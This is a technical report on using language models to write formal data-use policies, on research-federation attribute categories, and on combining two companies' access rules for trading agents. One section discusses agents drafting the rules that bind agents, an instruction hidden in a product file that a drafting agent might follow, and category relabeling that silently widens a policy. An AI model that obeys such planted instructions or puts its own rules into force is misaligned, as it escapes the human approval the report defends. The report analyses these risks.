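Few companies have staff who can write ODRL, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary text into it. In *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies*, Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models a description of ODRL's concepts and tested them on 12 cases from a German cultural dataspace. In one case, a theater in Augsburg offered its showtimes to certain subscribers in Germany until a fixed date. With only the official list of concepts, the models invented properties that ODRL doesn't have or put real terms in the wrong place. A plain-language guide with examples helped, and so did a second pass in which the model checked its work against 16 or 17 correction rules.

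The reported accuracy of "up to 91.95%" is for a single case after that second pass, not an average. The paper also prints the underlying fraction as 217/336, which is about 65%, but 217/236 would give the stated figure. The scoring covered form, such as identifiers and data types, as well as content. The team ran each combination of case, model and method once. The study shows that guidance helps, but it is too small to give a reliable error rate.

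In *AgentODRL*, Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) ran a much larger test. They began with 70 cases from sources such as research papers, licenses and privacy laws. They then used a language model to vary the names, data and settings while preserving the logic, and had 770 cases after a manual review. Of these, 440 contained one simple policy, 220 several separate policies, and 110 had clauses that depended on other clauses.

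The system divides the work among several agents. One replaces cross-references with the text they refer to, another splits a document into separate policies, and a third writes the ODRL. A validator sends back any errors of form, up to eight times. A small model trained for the purpose also lists the points in the original text so the writing agent can check that it has included each one.

Zhong and colleagues scored form and meaning separately. With the writing agent and its two checks, GPT-4.1 scored 99.9% for form and 97.9% for meaning, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 92.0% and 72.4%. On clauses that depended on others, GPT-4.1-nano's score for meaning fell to 61.5%, but it rose to 82.0% on those clauses when a stronger model first resolved the references and split the text.

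Correct form is weak evidence that a translation kept the meaning. Using the earlier method with correction rules, GPT-4.1 scored 96.3% for form on the interdependent clauses but only 79.0% for meaning. The scores for meaning are uncertain, because one language model listed the points that each translation should contain and two others graded the translations. The 770 cases also contain only 70 underlying patterns. But all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

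Tests on other policy languages in 2026 still found large differences between methods. *AutoCedar* (2026) compared two ways of having a model write a Cedar policy. The first asks the model for the policy directly. The second turns each requirement into a small statement that people can review, then has the model write the policy and checks it against those statements. Out of 316 access requests, policies from the first method could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. Policies from the second could express 270 and decided 268 correctly.

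A wrong translation can be hard to spot, because the translated policy may run without errors and look right to a reader while granting access that nobody approved. Suppose a model attaches Alder's 90-day limit to price quotations instead of staff names. The comparison then shows no conflict, Alder's agent sends the name, and Alder can't take it back. A translation can also introduce a conflict that isn't in the original rules, which is less harmful but could block an order both companies want.

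Automatic consistency checks catch few of these mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier project that planted errors in correct policies, then ran five tests for problems such as rules that both allow and deny the same access. The tests caught only 9.2% of the errors. A policy with the wrong time limit is still consistent, so someone has to compare the formal rule with the original text, ideally using concrete questions such as "May Birch still hold this name on day 100?"

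### Agents that write the rules they must obey

Lee and Lee, who work for a Korean trade-document network, argue that even an accurate translator needs an outside check. If agents draft the policies that limit what agents may do, they are helping to write their own rules, a problem Lee and Lee call the *authorship hazard*. They propose letting agents draft policies but never put them into force. A person must approve the exact draft, and the publishing system accepts nothing without that approval.

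The agent that writes a policy is usually not the one that has to obey it, as when Alder's drafting agent writes rules that limit Birch's agent. Lee and Lee argue that the drafting agent can still be manipulated, because it reads material that outsiders can influence. Birch could hide an instruction in a product file, and Alder's agent might follow it when it next drafts a rule. Lee and Lee looked at four systems that generate policies or related files, including AgentODRL and the 2025 method of Mustafa and colleagues, and found that none included a step in which someone authorized the result for real use. The studies set out to measure translation quality, so the omission isn't a flaw in them, but a company that deployed such a system would have to add the step.

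Lee and Lee's most useful finding is that a policy can start allowing more requests without any change to its text. They took a sample agreement about trade documents, made 90 separate edits and tested each on 344,512 possible requests. Six of the edits only moved a field, such as the name of the company receiving the goods, into a less sensitive category. All six let through requests that the policy had previously blocked and reduced the number of fields that the recipient's system had to anonymize. A check of the policy's text alone missed all six. In Alder's case, an agent could relabel phone numbers as "order data", and the 90-day rule would no longer cover them even though its wording was the same.

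Lee and Lee therefore want people to approve changes to categories as well as to rules. They criticize AgenticRei on this point because Joshi and colleagues present it as an advantage that extending the list of concepts automatically updates the policy.

The experiment shows that such edits can work, but not how often they happen, because Lee and Lee designed the edits themselves and tested them in their own model of the rules. They also counted an edit as flagged once it reached a reviewer, without testing whether reviewers would notice the problem. Reviewers' time is also limited. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organizations, depending on how many drafts each submits.

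### The same word with two meanings

A label can have the wrong effect without anyone changing it if two companies read it differently, as with "order record". Reid and colleagues call this *semantic divergence*. Suppose Alder's agent sends an order marked "authorized: yes", meaning that the price is within its spending limit. Birch's agent takes it to mean that a person at Alder approved the order. Formal rules don't remove this problem, and may hide it, because software that finds the same word in both policies will treat it as the same condition. Reid and colleagues also warn that a hostile agent could exploit the ambiguity.

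The main remedy is a shared vocabulary. The companies' agreement defines terms such as "delivery" and "place order", and their systems reject messages that don't follow a common format. The format check can confirm that the "authorized" field contains "yes" or "no", but not that both companies mean the same thing by "yes". A definition helps most if it refers to something both sides can check. For example, "authorized" could mean that Alder's server has issued a valid token for this order and amount.

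Software can also use a shared vocabulary to work out how different words relate. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Bavarian library that lets others use its German-language manuscripts in Europe for non-commercial purposes. A French archive asks to use them in France, in French, for scientific research. The method lists all the concepts in the vocabulary that satisfy each condition. If the two sides' lists overlap, the conditions are compatible, and if they provably don't, the conditions conflict. If the vocabulary lacks the necessary information, the result is "unknown". Here the places are compatible because France is in Europe, but the languages conflict. The result for the purposes is "unknown" because the vocabulary doesn't specify whether scientific research is commercial.

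The method also works when each side has its own vocabulary, if someone has matched the terms. When a term has no match, the result is "unknown", never a false conflict. Two automated provers agreed on all 154 test problems, although the test vocabularies had at most ten concepts. The method compares individual conditions, so other software has to handle whole rules and their obligations.

For Alder and Birch, "unknown" would be a useful answer to whether an order record includes the contact's name, because the agents would know to ask. But the method relies on the vocabulary's contents being correct. If the vocabulary wrongly defines order records as quantities, prices and dates, the software will report that the retention rules are compatible, with no sign of a problem.

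A shared vocabulary also gives each company some influence over the other's rules. Birch could weaken Alder's 90-day rule without changing Alder's policy by redefining "staff contact details" to leave out phone numbers. Both companies should therefore have to approve any change to a definition, just as they would a change to the contract.

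## Agreeing on standard terms in advance

Even with a shared vocabulary, Alder and Birch would each have to compare their rules with those of every company they trade with. Organizations can avoid this by jointly writing a few standard sets of terms, so that each decides only once which sets to accept. Universities have used this method for over a decade to let one another's staff use research services, and have published frank accounts of where it fails.

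### Logins that succeed and services that don't work

eduGAIN links national identity federations, mostly of universities and research institutes, so that federated login works across borders. GÉANT, which connects Europe's national research networks, runs it and made it an official service in April 2011, according to GÉANT's *eduGAIN*. A researcher in Warsaw can log in to a wiki in Amsterdam with a Warsaw account. Along with the login, the Warsaw identity provider can send *attributes*, which are pieces of information about the user. The wiki needs a name to credit the researcher's edits and an email address for correspondence. It also needs an identifier that never changes, so that it can recognize the researcher next time.

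Many universities sent none of these. Most identity providers in eduGAIN share only opaque identifiers by default, according to the Australian federation AAF, and a service that needs more has to negotiate with each university. As a result, users' logins succeeded, but the wiki couldn't identify them and often couldn't let them in. This happened often enough that CLARIN, a European network for language research, wrote a form letter telling universities that their users couldn't get into a service because attributes were missing.

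The universities were cautious because names and email addresses are personal data under European law, and an administrator who releases them to the wrong service may be held responsible. GÉANT offers a test in which a university's identity provider receives a request for attributes from a service that has no label showing what kind of service it is. If the identity provider releases nothing, the result is "Good data privacy but bad usability". If it releases what the service asked for, the result is "Good usability but bad data privacy". No better result is possible, because without a label the identity provider can't distinguish a research wiki from any other website.

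Separate agreements between each identity provider and each service would not have solved this. eduGAIN currently lists 6,435 identity providers and 4,030 services, or about 25.9 million possible pairs. Most pairs will never need an agreement, since few people at a music college use particle physics software, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. A researcher who needs a service today can't wait for two legal departments to negotiate.

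### One label and one bundle

The US federation InCommon devised a remedy, and REFEDS, a body that writes common specifications for these federations, extended it to the rest of the world. It sorts services into *entity categories*, which are labels that tell a university what a service is for and which attributes it needs. The best established is Research and Scholarship. Under REFEDS's *Research and Scholarship Entity Category* (2016), it works like this:

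1. A service applies to its *registrar*, normally the federation in its own country.
2. The registrar checks that the service supports research or scholarship, meets some technical requirements and lists a technical contact.
3. If the service passes, the registrar adds the label to its entry in the list that all the federations share.
4. A university that supports the category sets its identity provider, once, to release a fixed bundle to every service with the label. The bundle contains a name, an email address and a lasting identifier, and may include the person's affiliation, such as "staff".
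5. When a researcher logs in, the identity provider finds the label and sends the bundle. No administrator has to do anything.

The service promises to use the attributes only for the purpose it registered. If it breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the registrar must remove the label.

A university can't claim to support the category if it releases the bundle to only some of the services in it. According to REFEDS's *Research & Scholarship Entity Category FAQ*, a university that releases the bundle only to services in its own country's federation doesn't qualify, but one that releases it for staff and not for students does. This strictness makes the label useful, because a service can expect the bundle from any university that claims support. The FAQ also limits the category to services that need personal data. A wiki qualifies because it has to show who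 wrote what, but an electronic journal doesn't, because it only needs confirmation that the reader belongs to a subscribing university.

### Categories for services that need less

REFEDS later added three categories that sort services by how much personal information they need. *Deployment Guidance for REFEDS Access Entity Categories* (Boomer, Bush and colleagues, 2024) compares what a university sends under each. The table also includes the Research and Scholarship category.

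| Attribute | Research and Scholarship | Personalized | Pseudonymous | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lasting identifier | Same at every service | Same at every service | Different at each service | None |
| Organization | Not in the bundle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affiliation | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How well the university checked the person's identity | Not in the bundle | Yes | Yes | No |

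The pseudonymous category suits a journal site that saves a reader's searches. The site recognizes the reader on each visit but can't match its records with another site's, because the university gives each site a different identifier for the same person.

If a service carries two of these labels, Boomer and colleagues advise a university to follow the more private one, so a service labeled both personalized and pseudonymous would not receive the user's name. InCommon prevents this among its own services by letting each register for only one label.

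None of the bundles shows what a person may do. REFEDS's *Personalized Access Entity Category* (2023) warns that services often use attributes such as affiliation to approximate who is authorized, which inevitably keeps out some authorized users and lets in some unauthorized ones.

### A code of conduct for nervous lawyers

Some universities worried more about what a service would do with attributes than about which ones to send. GÉANT wrote its Data Protection Code of Conduct for these universities and published the first version in 2013. The current version has 17 clauses on how a service must handle personal data. It limits each service to the attributes it needs instead of using a fixed bundle. One clause protects the university from damage that a service causes by breaking the code.

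The code never gained official approval. According to REFEDS, European data protection authorities rejected the first version, which GÉANT presented in 2014, because it added too little to the law it summarized. GÉANT then expanded it from four pages to 26. In 2020, Dutch regulators said GÉANT could not yet submit a code that covered transfers outside Europe, because the guidelines for those didn't exist. GÉANT gave up on approval, and REFEDS published the code as a best practice. A university that relies on it has the service's promise, but no regulator has said that the promise is enough.

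### How many take part

At the end of 2025, 2,125 of eduGAIN's 6,202 identity providers supported Research and Scholarship, and 463 of its 3,906 services had the label, according to GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026). For the Code of Conduct, the figures were 882 identity providers and 312 services. GÉANT did not count the three newer categories because adoption was still at a very early stage.

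About a third of identity providers are taking part after more than a decade, which is a modest share but far more than the 39 that GÉANT counted in about 2015. The category covers 983,875 pairs of universities and services, yet it took only 2,588 decisions, one for each of the 2,125 universities and 463 services. Those pairs are about 4% of all possible pairs, but that figure makes the category look worse than it is, since many services don't need personal data and so can't join.

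The best evidence on why universities stayed out comes from the United States and is now eight years old. Christ (2018), in *Recommendations of the Attributes for Collaboration and Federation Working Group*, reports that only about 15% of InCommon's identity providers had opted in to the category, or 30% counting an older version that worked only within InCommon. A lack of researchers didn't explain the low rate, since the working group checked the user lists of six research services and found users at 403 of InCommon's 499 colleges and universities. When an administrator said at one meeting that their campus didn't need the category because it had no researchers, someone in the room checked a user list and found 16.

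The main reason institutions hadn't joined the category was that they hadn't heard of it. The working group interviewed the chief information officers of seven institutions that had researchers but hadn't joined, and six didn't know the category existed. After learning about it, six said they would adopt it, though three of those called it a low priority. Several thought requests should come from professors or librarians, and two said no professor had asked. In a survey of just over 130 organizations, about a third were unfamiliar with the category. The share across InCommon was probably higher, because over 40% of respondents already took part, far more than in InCommon as a whole.

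Law played a larger part in Germany, where administrators told GÉANT in about 2015 that strict and complex data protection rules made them reluctant to release data. In France, administrators disliked changing a working login system in case they broke it. When the French federation sent them ready-made settings for its own national categories, most installed the settings for every category at once, which was easy but released more data than necessary.

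Christ recommended that InCommon require support for the category and that its standard software release the bundle by default. The US National Science Foundation had already begun asking applicants to one of its grant programs whether they supported the category. eduGAIN as a whole has been slower to require support. GÉANT's *Proposals for additional scope checking in eduGAIN* (March 2026) still treated mandatory support for one of the newer categories as a possibility.

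### What categories can't do

Categories work for needs that many organizations share. Groups of European universities now offer joint degrees, whose students need one identity to enroll, study and graduate across several institutions. *User identity* (Tück, 2026) describes how the existing tools, built for research, don't fit this need. The standard format has no place for some of the students' attributes. The university groups have therefore built their own solutions, which don't work elsewhere and may fail when the person who built them leaves.

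A category also depends on whoever assigns the labels. *Rethinking eduGAIN Trust*, an undated draft proposal, points out that no independent body checks whether registrars and members follow the rules. As a result, some universities don't trust labels from other countries and withhold the attributes anyway. CLARIN's letter suggests how this affects services, since its users failed to get into services that had both the Research and Scholarship and Code of Conduct labels. The draft proposes that eduGAIN verify registrars, then either remove labels issued by those that fail or mark labels issued by those that pass. Removing labels is simpler for universities and gives registrars a stronger reason to comply, but it would cut off services that currently work.

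Agreeing on standard terms also leaves local rules in place. In November 2025, Norwegian researchers working with the physics laboratory CERN couldn't get the digital certificates they needed. GÉANT's rules for those certificates called for a particular identifier, but HARICA, which issues them, had not listed it as required, and Norway's federation may release only what a service explicitly requires. HARICA had planned the change but not yet made it, so Vada (2025), in *Problems with Harica*, asked colleagues on a mailing list how to put more pressure on HARICA. Norway used a workaround in the meantime. A colleague in Sweden replied that Swedish universities were configuring the release by hand, partly because the certificates also needed an attribute that was too sensitive to release automatically.

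This policy conflict was about as easy to resolve as one can be. Nobody in the exchange objected to sending the identifier, and HARICA could have fixed the problem by adding one item to a list. Even so, software that followed Norway's rule would not have sent the identifier.

### A fixed list of contract terms

Catena-X, a network for sharing car-industry data such as a part's carbon footprint, standardizes the terms that members use to write their policies. Each pair of companies used to negotiate most of its terms from scratch, and Catena-X says this accounted for much of the time new members took to start exchanging data.

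Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0* limits members to terms from a published list, with the values that the list allows. Each term has a short ODRL code that software can compare and a legal clause that lawyers can read. For example, one code stands for a clause that lets the recipient use carbon data to calculate its own products' footprints. Members must accept the network's common rules and state a purpose in every offer they publish. All terms in an offer apply together, so members cannot write "either delete the data or pay a fee".

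Two companies can make up a purpose that isn't on the standard list, such as "PublishDataOnCompanyWebPage", but must then agree separately on what it means legally. They can also refer to an outside contract by its number and choose whether that contract or the standard clauses take precedence if they conflict. Software can confirm that both sides gave the same number, but not what the contract contains. The number itself can also be wrong, as in Catena-X's own worked example, where the policy refers to contract 250620197 and the resulting agreement refers to contract 270620197.

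Changing the list also creates extra work for suppliers. Cofinity-X, which operates services for the network, tells suppliers that have moved to the new release to write separate contract definitions for customers on the old one, even when customers on both releases want the same data.

A university that supports a category has agreed to a particular exchange, so it shares the data, but a Catena-X supplier can still choose terms from the shared list that a customer won't accept. If the supplier limits use to one year and the customer wants no limit, the list makes the disagreement obvious but doesn't settle it.

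### Categories for agents

A set of categories for agents could combine the two, with fixed exchanges for common dealings and a short list of terms inside each. For orders of machine parts, three might be enough to begin with:

| Category | Buyer's agent sends | Seller accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Price inquiry | Company name and product details | Neither side is committed |
| Order with a department contact | The above, proof of authority for this order, and a department's address | No request for a person's name |
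| Order with a named contact | The above, plus a name and phone number | Use for this order only, in a stated region, with deletion by a stated day |

Ohio's manufacturers' association, to which Birch belongs, could act as registrar. It would ask Birch why it needs a person's name, as registrars ask research services. If Birch only wants someone to call about a late delivery, a department's number would do, and the association would give Birch the label for department contacts, which could be a trust mark in OpenID Federation. Alder would decide once that its agent may place such orders with any labeled seller, and the agent would check for the label before sending anything. If a seller had labels for both kinds of order, Alder's agent would use the more private one, as Boomer and colleagues advise.

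Categories for agents would need some things that the university categories leave out. Each category would have to name its operations, such as "place order", because A2A requests are free text. It would also have to specify what counts as proof of authority, since a label describes a kind of seller and doesn't show that Alder approved an €18,000 purchase. The association would have to check more than a registrar does now. A registrar for Research and Scholarship doesn't check whether a wiki deletes old accounts, but Alder would rely on that kind of promise if it ever sent a name. Removing a dishonest seller's label would protect the next buyer, but the seller would still have the names it had already received.

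Birch would still have to change its own rule that every order needs a named contact, because the association can't change it. The category gives Birch a better reason to make the change, since doing so once would open its order system to every buyer that supports the label. If Birch refuses, or if an order fits none of the categories, the agents still have to reconcile two separate policies.

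## Combining the rules of two organizations

Once the rules are in comparable form, each company's policy engine can check the same proposed action and return a verdict. If the action is sending an employee's name to Ohio, Birch's engine would return "permit" and Alder's would return "deny". The companies then need a *combining rule*, which turns the two verdicts into one.

Designers of access control systems have long needed such rules, because several departments of one company may have policies on the same file. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), a draft successor to XACML, describes a situation closer to Alder's. The owner of personal information sets part of the policy on disclosing it, the company that holds the information sets the rest, and software has to combine the two to answer a single request.

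### Turning two verdicts into one

Software can deny an action if either organization denies it, or permit the action if either organization permits it. It can also go through a list of policies in order and follow the first one that applies, or report a conflict and leave the decision to someone else.

XACML has a version of each. An XACML policy can return "permit" or "deny", but it can also return "not applicable" if it doesn't cover the action, or "indeterminate" if the check fails, for example because a fact is missing. In ODRL, by contrast, a policy's author labels it with what should happen if a permission and a prohibition clash after software merges it with another policy. The table follows the XACML specification, published by the standards body OASIS, and W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*.

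| Combining rule | One permits, one denies | One permits, the other doesn't cover the action | One permits, the other's check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Usually an error |
| XACML permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| XACML first-applicable | Verdict of the policy listed first | Permit | Error if the failed policy is listed first, otherwise permit |
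| XACML only-one-applicable | Error | Permit | Error |
| ODRL "prohibit" | Deny | Permit | Depends on the software |
| ODRL "perm" | Permit | Permit | Depends on the software |
| ODRL "invalid" (the default) | The whole merged policy is void | Permit | Depends on the software |

Permit-overrides is useful inside one company, where a manager may need to make exceptions. Between companies, it would let Birch cancel Alder's prohibition by writing a permission. First-applicable gives the same power to whichever company's policy comes first. Only-one-applicable would fail on nearly every order, since an order normally falls under both companies' policies.

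Deny-overrides comes closest to what two independent companies need, but if Birch permits its agent to pass a phone number to a freight carrier and Alder's policy doesn't mention carriers, the result is "permit". *Intersection* is stricter because it allows an action only if both policies allow it. XACML users can build it by first putting each company's policy inside a rule called deny-unless-permit, which turns every result except "permit" into "deny", and then combining the two results with deny-overrides. Applying deny-unless-permit directly to the pair would be a serious mistake, because it permits an action if either policy does.

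Companies can also disagree about which combining rule to use. If Alder labels its ODRL policy "prohibit" and Birch labels its own "perm", any conflict between a permission and a prohibition voids the entire merged policy.

Checks that software can't complete need as much care as denials. W3C requires software to stop if a policy uses an additional vocabulary that the software doesn't recognize. Salas and colleagues propose counting conditions that software can't evaluate as false. This is safe for a permission, which then doesn't apply, but it can disable a prohibition. Suppose Alder permits its agent to send contact details to suppliers and separately forbids sending them outside the EU. If a request leaves out the destination, the condition "outside the EU" counts as false, the prohibition doesn't apply, and the agent sends the details. Alder can avoid this by permitting the transfer only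 if the destination is inside the EU, so that a missing destination blocks it.

### Microsoft's proposal for calls between organizations

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open-source software in April, checks agents' actions against written rules. Its architecture decision records (ADRs) explain major design choices. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026) chooses intersection when one organization's agent calls another's tool, meaning that both organizations' rules must allow the call. It does so because the tool's owner controls access to the tool, the agent's principal controls what the agent may do, and neither should be able to override the other.

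If Alder's agent called Birch's ordering tool, the design would work like this:

1. Alder's agent sends its request with a token that proves its identity. It can attach signed claims about Alder's limits, which list the purposes the agent may act for, the countries where data may go and the highest level of trust at which it may operate.
2. Birch's software evaluates Birch's policy and Alder's claims.
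3. If both allow the call, it goes ahead.
4. If not, Birch's software returns a structured refusal.

The refusal contains a code for one of four reasons: the agent's side forbids the call, the tool's side forbids it, both sides allow it but their conditions conflict, or the software could not evaluate a policy, perhaps because a request timed out. The refusal also contains the time, a unique number and a short message, which must not reveal the details of any rule. If Alder's staff want to know more, they can quote the number to Birch, and each company can look up the refusal in its own logs.

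The design needs no shared database, and Birch never has to show Alder its full policy. Alder is in a weaker position because it discloses some of its limits and has to trust Birch's software to apply them. The claims are also optional. If Alder's agent sends none, Birch's software checks only Birch's policy, so Alder still needs its own policy engine to stop forbidden requests before its agent sends them.

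An early check matters most for personal data. Alder's agent sends the claims with the request, so if the request contains an employee's name, Birch will have the name by the time its software rejects the request. Microsoft's partial remedy is for each organization to publish the countries where it processes data. Alder's agent could then see that Birch processes orders in the United States and stop before sending the name. The agent should attach Alder's country limit only to requests that contain staff details, or it would block every order that Birch processes in Ohio.

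The retention conflict would be harder to catch because the proposed claims have no field for how long the recipient may keep data, so Alder could not state its 90-day rule in them. Microsoft left the full treatment of data rules to a later document.

ADR 0008, dated April 24, 2026, is only a proposal. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the project's index, still listed it as "proposed" in June 2026, along with the identity design it depends on. The index uses "accepted" for decisions that developers have implemented. By June, Microsoft had accepted a narrower rule, that the toolkit refuses an action if the policy check fails. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a May proposal about distributing policy files, refers to ADR 0008 as the design for live calls between organizations. Microsoft reports no results from using the design between real companies, so the case for it rests on its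 reasoning.

### When both sides permit an action on conflicting terms

The code for conflicting conditions covers cases where both verdicts are "permit" but the conditions attached to them conflict. Without Alder's rule that names must stay in the EU, Alder's engine would permit its agent to give Birch a name on condition that Birch deletes it after 90 days. Birch's engine would permit the order on condition that Birch keeps the record for seven years. Software that compares only the verdicts would let the order through, so it has to compare the conditions as well. ADR 0008 has a code for this result but no procedure for detecting it.

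Formal comparison of policies supplies part of the procedure. Salas and colleagues treat a policy as a test that a list of events either passes or fails. One such list might contain the single event "Birch deleted the name on day 60". They say that policy *p* is contained in policy *q* if every list that passes *p* also passes *q*, which makes *p* at least as strict as *q*. They use this to define two kinds of conflict:

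- A *symmetric conflict* exists if any list of events passes one policy and fails the other. This suits a negotiation in which neither side will change any of its rules.
- An *asymmetric conflict* exists if the requester's policy is not contained in the provider's. This is the comparison that Birch failed earlier, partly because it had not agreed to delete the name.

Their software for the asymmetric test already supports negotiations in a research project on data marketplaces.

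The symmetric and asymmetric tests are both stricter than checking whether two policies overlap. The companies' payment rules overlap between 45 and 50 days, but they are in symmetric conflict because they differ, and in asymmetric conflict whichever company makes the request, because each allows periods that the other rejects. The right test for a policy conflict is whether *any* outcome passes both policies. The payment rules pass this test, but the retention rules fail it. Two companies that only need one workable deal can use this weaker test, while a data supplier that wants assurance about everything a customer might do needs the asymmetric one.

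### Merging rules before anyone makes a request

OpenID Federation combines the rules themselves instead of verdicts on a request. Software starts at the top of a chain of authorities, with the trust anchor's rules for members' technical settings, and merges in each lower authority's rules in turn. According to Hedberg and colleagues, a lower authority can tighten the rules it inherits but can't relax them. If two authorities' rules can't be merged, the software must reject the whole chain.

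How the software merges two rules depends on their type. For lists of allowed values, it keeps only the values on both lists. For lists of required values, it keeps every value on either list.

Hedberg and colleagues give an example of two rules that can be merged. A trust anchor lets services prove their identity with either a private key or a certificate, and an authority below it allows only certificates. The merged rule allows only certificates, so a service that uses one passes.

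Santesson, in *[Federation] Problems with mandatory merge strategy for path processing of metadata*, argues that a merge fails unless everyone gets their way. The argument is part of a dispute with the standard's editors that arose from work on Swedish login federations. In the example, Federation A requires its identity providers to accept both shared secrets and private keys from websites, because some of A's websites can't use private keys. Federation B allows only private keys. When A joins B, the merged rule would have to both require and exclude shared secrets, so the software rejects the chain. An identity provider that supports both methods therefore can't serve B's websites, even though it could use private keys with all of them.

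Michael Jones, one of the editors, replied that A should change its rule if it wanted to join B. He also worried that letting B override A's rules could impose settings that a member's software didn't support. That objection is good in general but doesn't apply here, because the identity provider had declared support for private keys. Jones's suggested change to A's rule would also have removed A's guarantee that every identity provider accepts both methods. The final standard kept the merging rule. Santesson's workaround was an extra instruction that tells software to ignore the rules of lower authorities.

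That workaround depends on B being above A in the chain, so it would not help Alder and Birch, which are equals. The example still shows them how a rule can block a dealing that has nothing to do with the rule's purpose. A's rule required shared secrets for the sake of A's own websites, and no website in B needed them. A company can avoid some conflicts by applying each rule only to dealings where the rule's purpose is relevant.

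Software may also fail to report that a merge has left nothing to choose from. Connect2id's *OpenID Federation policy guide* describes the standard's two ways to write a list of allowed values. With the first, for settings that have a single value, merging two lists with nothing in common causes an error. With the second, for settings that can have several values, the same merge produces an empty list, which counts as valid. If Alder and Birch used the second kind for the countries where Birch may hold a name, the merge would succeed but allow no country. Their software would need a separate check for empty lists.

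### Applying intersection to the pump order

For the pump order, each company's rules can be written as the values that company accepts.

| Matter | Alder accepts | Birch accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total price | Up to €20,000 | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Payment period | 45 days or more | 50 days or less | 45 to 50 days |
| Where Birch holds the contact's name | In the EU | In Ohio | Nothing |
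| How long Birch keeps the name | At most 90 days | At least seven years | Nothing |

Under intersection, the order can go ahead only if every row has a value that both companies accept. Two rows have none, and no discount or change in the payment period can make up for that, so the companies lose an €18,000 sale because of one person's contact details.

They can resolve the retention conflict by splitting the record. Birch's order record contains the products, quantities, prices and dates, as well as the contact's name and phone number. Alder's deletion rule covers only the name and phone number, while Birch's retention rule covers the whole record. Birch can store the contact details in a separate file, linked to the order by the order number. It keeps the order for seven years and deletes the contact file after 90 days. The remaining record shows what Alder bought and what it paid.

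Moving the name to another file resolves the conflict only if Birch also decides that its seven-year rule no longer covers that file. Splitting the record makes this a much smaller concession, because Birch keeps its accounts and gives up only a name it probably won't need. Birch can't make this concession if a statute requires it to keep the name.

Birch also has to find the other copies of the name, since deleting the contact file doesn't remove them. The name may appear in an order confirmation, a delivery note or a comment such as "call Ms. Weber if the truck is late". If Birch must keep its invoices unchanged, the split will work only if Birch leaves names off them from the start.

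Splitting the record doesn't solve the location problem, because the name would still be kept in Ohio for up to 90 days. A department's contact address, or *role address*, may solve both problems, as in the order categories for agents. Neither of Alder's rules covers it, so Birch can keep it in Ohio for seven years. It may also be more useful to Birch, because it still works after the employee who placed the order has left. Hedberg and colleagues let federation members list people's names and phone numbers as contacts, but every contact in their worked example is a role address, such as a help desk's.

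Birch still has to accept a department as a "named contact". Alder's agent should not settle this by testing whether the form accepts "Purchasing Department" as a name, because the form may check only that the field isn't empty, while Birch's rule may require a person. Alder should also make sure the role address doesn't identify someone, as it might in a department with one employee. If both companies accept the address, the last two rows of the table no longer apply, and the order can go ahead with payment in 45 to 50 days.

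### The costs of requiring both sides to agree

Intersection's main advantage is that neither company can use its own policy to weaken the other's. Birch can't give Alder's agent permission to send a name, however many permissions it writes. This makes intersection a sensible default for disclosures, because Alder can usually place an order again after a mistaken refusal, but it can't take back a name that its agent has sent.

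The drawback is that intersection also refuses dealings that both companies want and could have made safe. It gives a rule the same force whether its author had a strong reason for it or copied it from an old template. Neither Alder nor Birch would object to a role address, but a combining rule only accepts or rejects the order it receives. Someone has to think of using a role address, and the agents need permission to propose it.

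Obligations add a further difficulty because they combine differently from permissions. When two companies combine permissions, they keep only what both allow, so the result can only shrink. If software combined obligations this way, it would drop both Alder's duty to delete and Birch's duty to keep, which neither company wants. The combined rules therefore have to include every obligation from both companies, and each one added can contradict those already there. OpenID Federation makes the same distinction when it shortens lists of allowed values and lengthens lists of required ones. Its merge failed because one federation required something the other didn't allow.

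XACML can produce unworkable or unpredictable results because it combines verdicts without comparing the duties attached to them. Suppose Alder and Birch both permit the order, but Alder attaches a duty to delete the name and Birch attaches a duty to keep it. Under deny-overrides, the result is "permit" with both duties attached, and the software that carries out the decision can't fulfill both. Under permit-overrides, the software may stop at the first "permit" it finds and attach only that company's duty, so the outcome can depend on which policy it checked first. OASIS warns that the resulting set of obligations "is not deterministic".

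Refusals can also be hard to diagnose. Microsoft acknowledges this and expects staff on both sides to contact each other about unclear refusals. In the pump order, Alder's agent could not tell from a code meaning "the conditions conflict" that leaving out the name might help, so it might offer a higher price or give up.

A more useful refusal would name the subject of the conflict, such as "retention of contact details", without giving Birch's seven-year limit. Alder's agent could then suggest a role address. This would reveal that Birch has a rule on the subject, which Microsoft's ban on exposing rule details might prohibit. For contact details, that disclosure seems acceptable if it saves the order. Payment terms are more sensitive, and there even an uninformative refusal can reveal a limit. If Alder's agent asks for 60 days, then 59, and so on until Birch's software accepts, it will learn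 that Birch's limit is 50.

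## When three or more organizations are involved

Birch hires Cedar, a freight carrier (unrelated to the policy language of that name), to take all 400 pumps from Ohio to Alder's factory in Germany. The order now has to satisfy three sets of rules, and comparing them two at a time can give the wrong answer.

Suppose Alder's loading dock accepts pumps on Mondays and Tuesdays. Birch wants its German technician there, and the technician is free on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Cedar's trucks reach the area on Mondays and Wednesdays. Each pair of companies has a day in common, but no day suits all three. If Alder and Birch settle on Tuesday, Birch's agent will find that Cedar can't come.

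Payment periods don't cause this problem, because each company accepts an unbroken range. If every two ranges overlap, the latest start comes no later than the earliest end, so all the ranges share at least one value. Lists with gaps can overlap in every pair and have no value common to all, but software can easily find the clash over delivery days by comparing all three lists at once. Access to files is harder to reconcile, because one company's permissions can extend another's.

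### Links that are safe only separately

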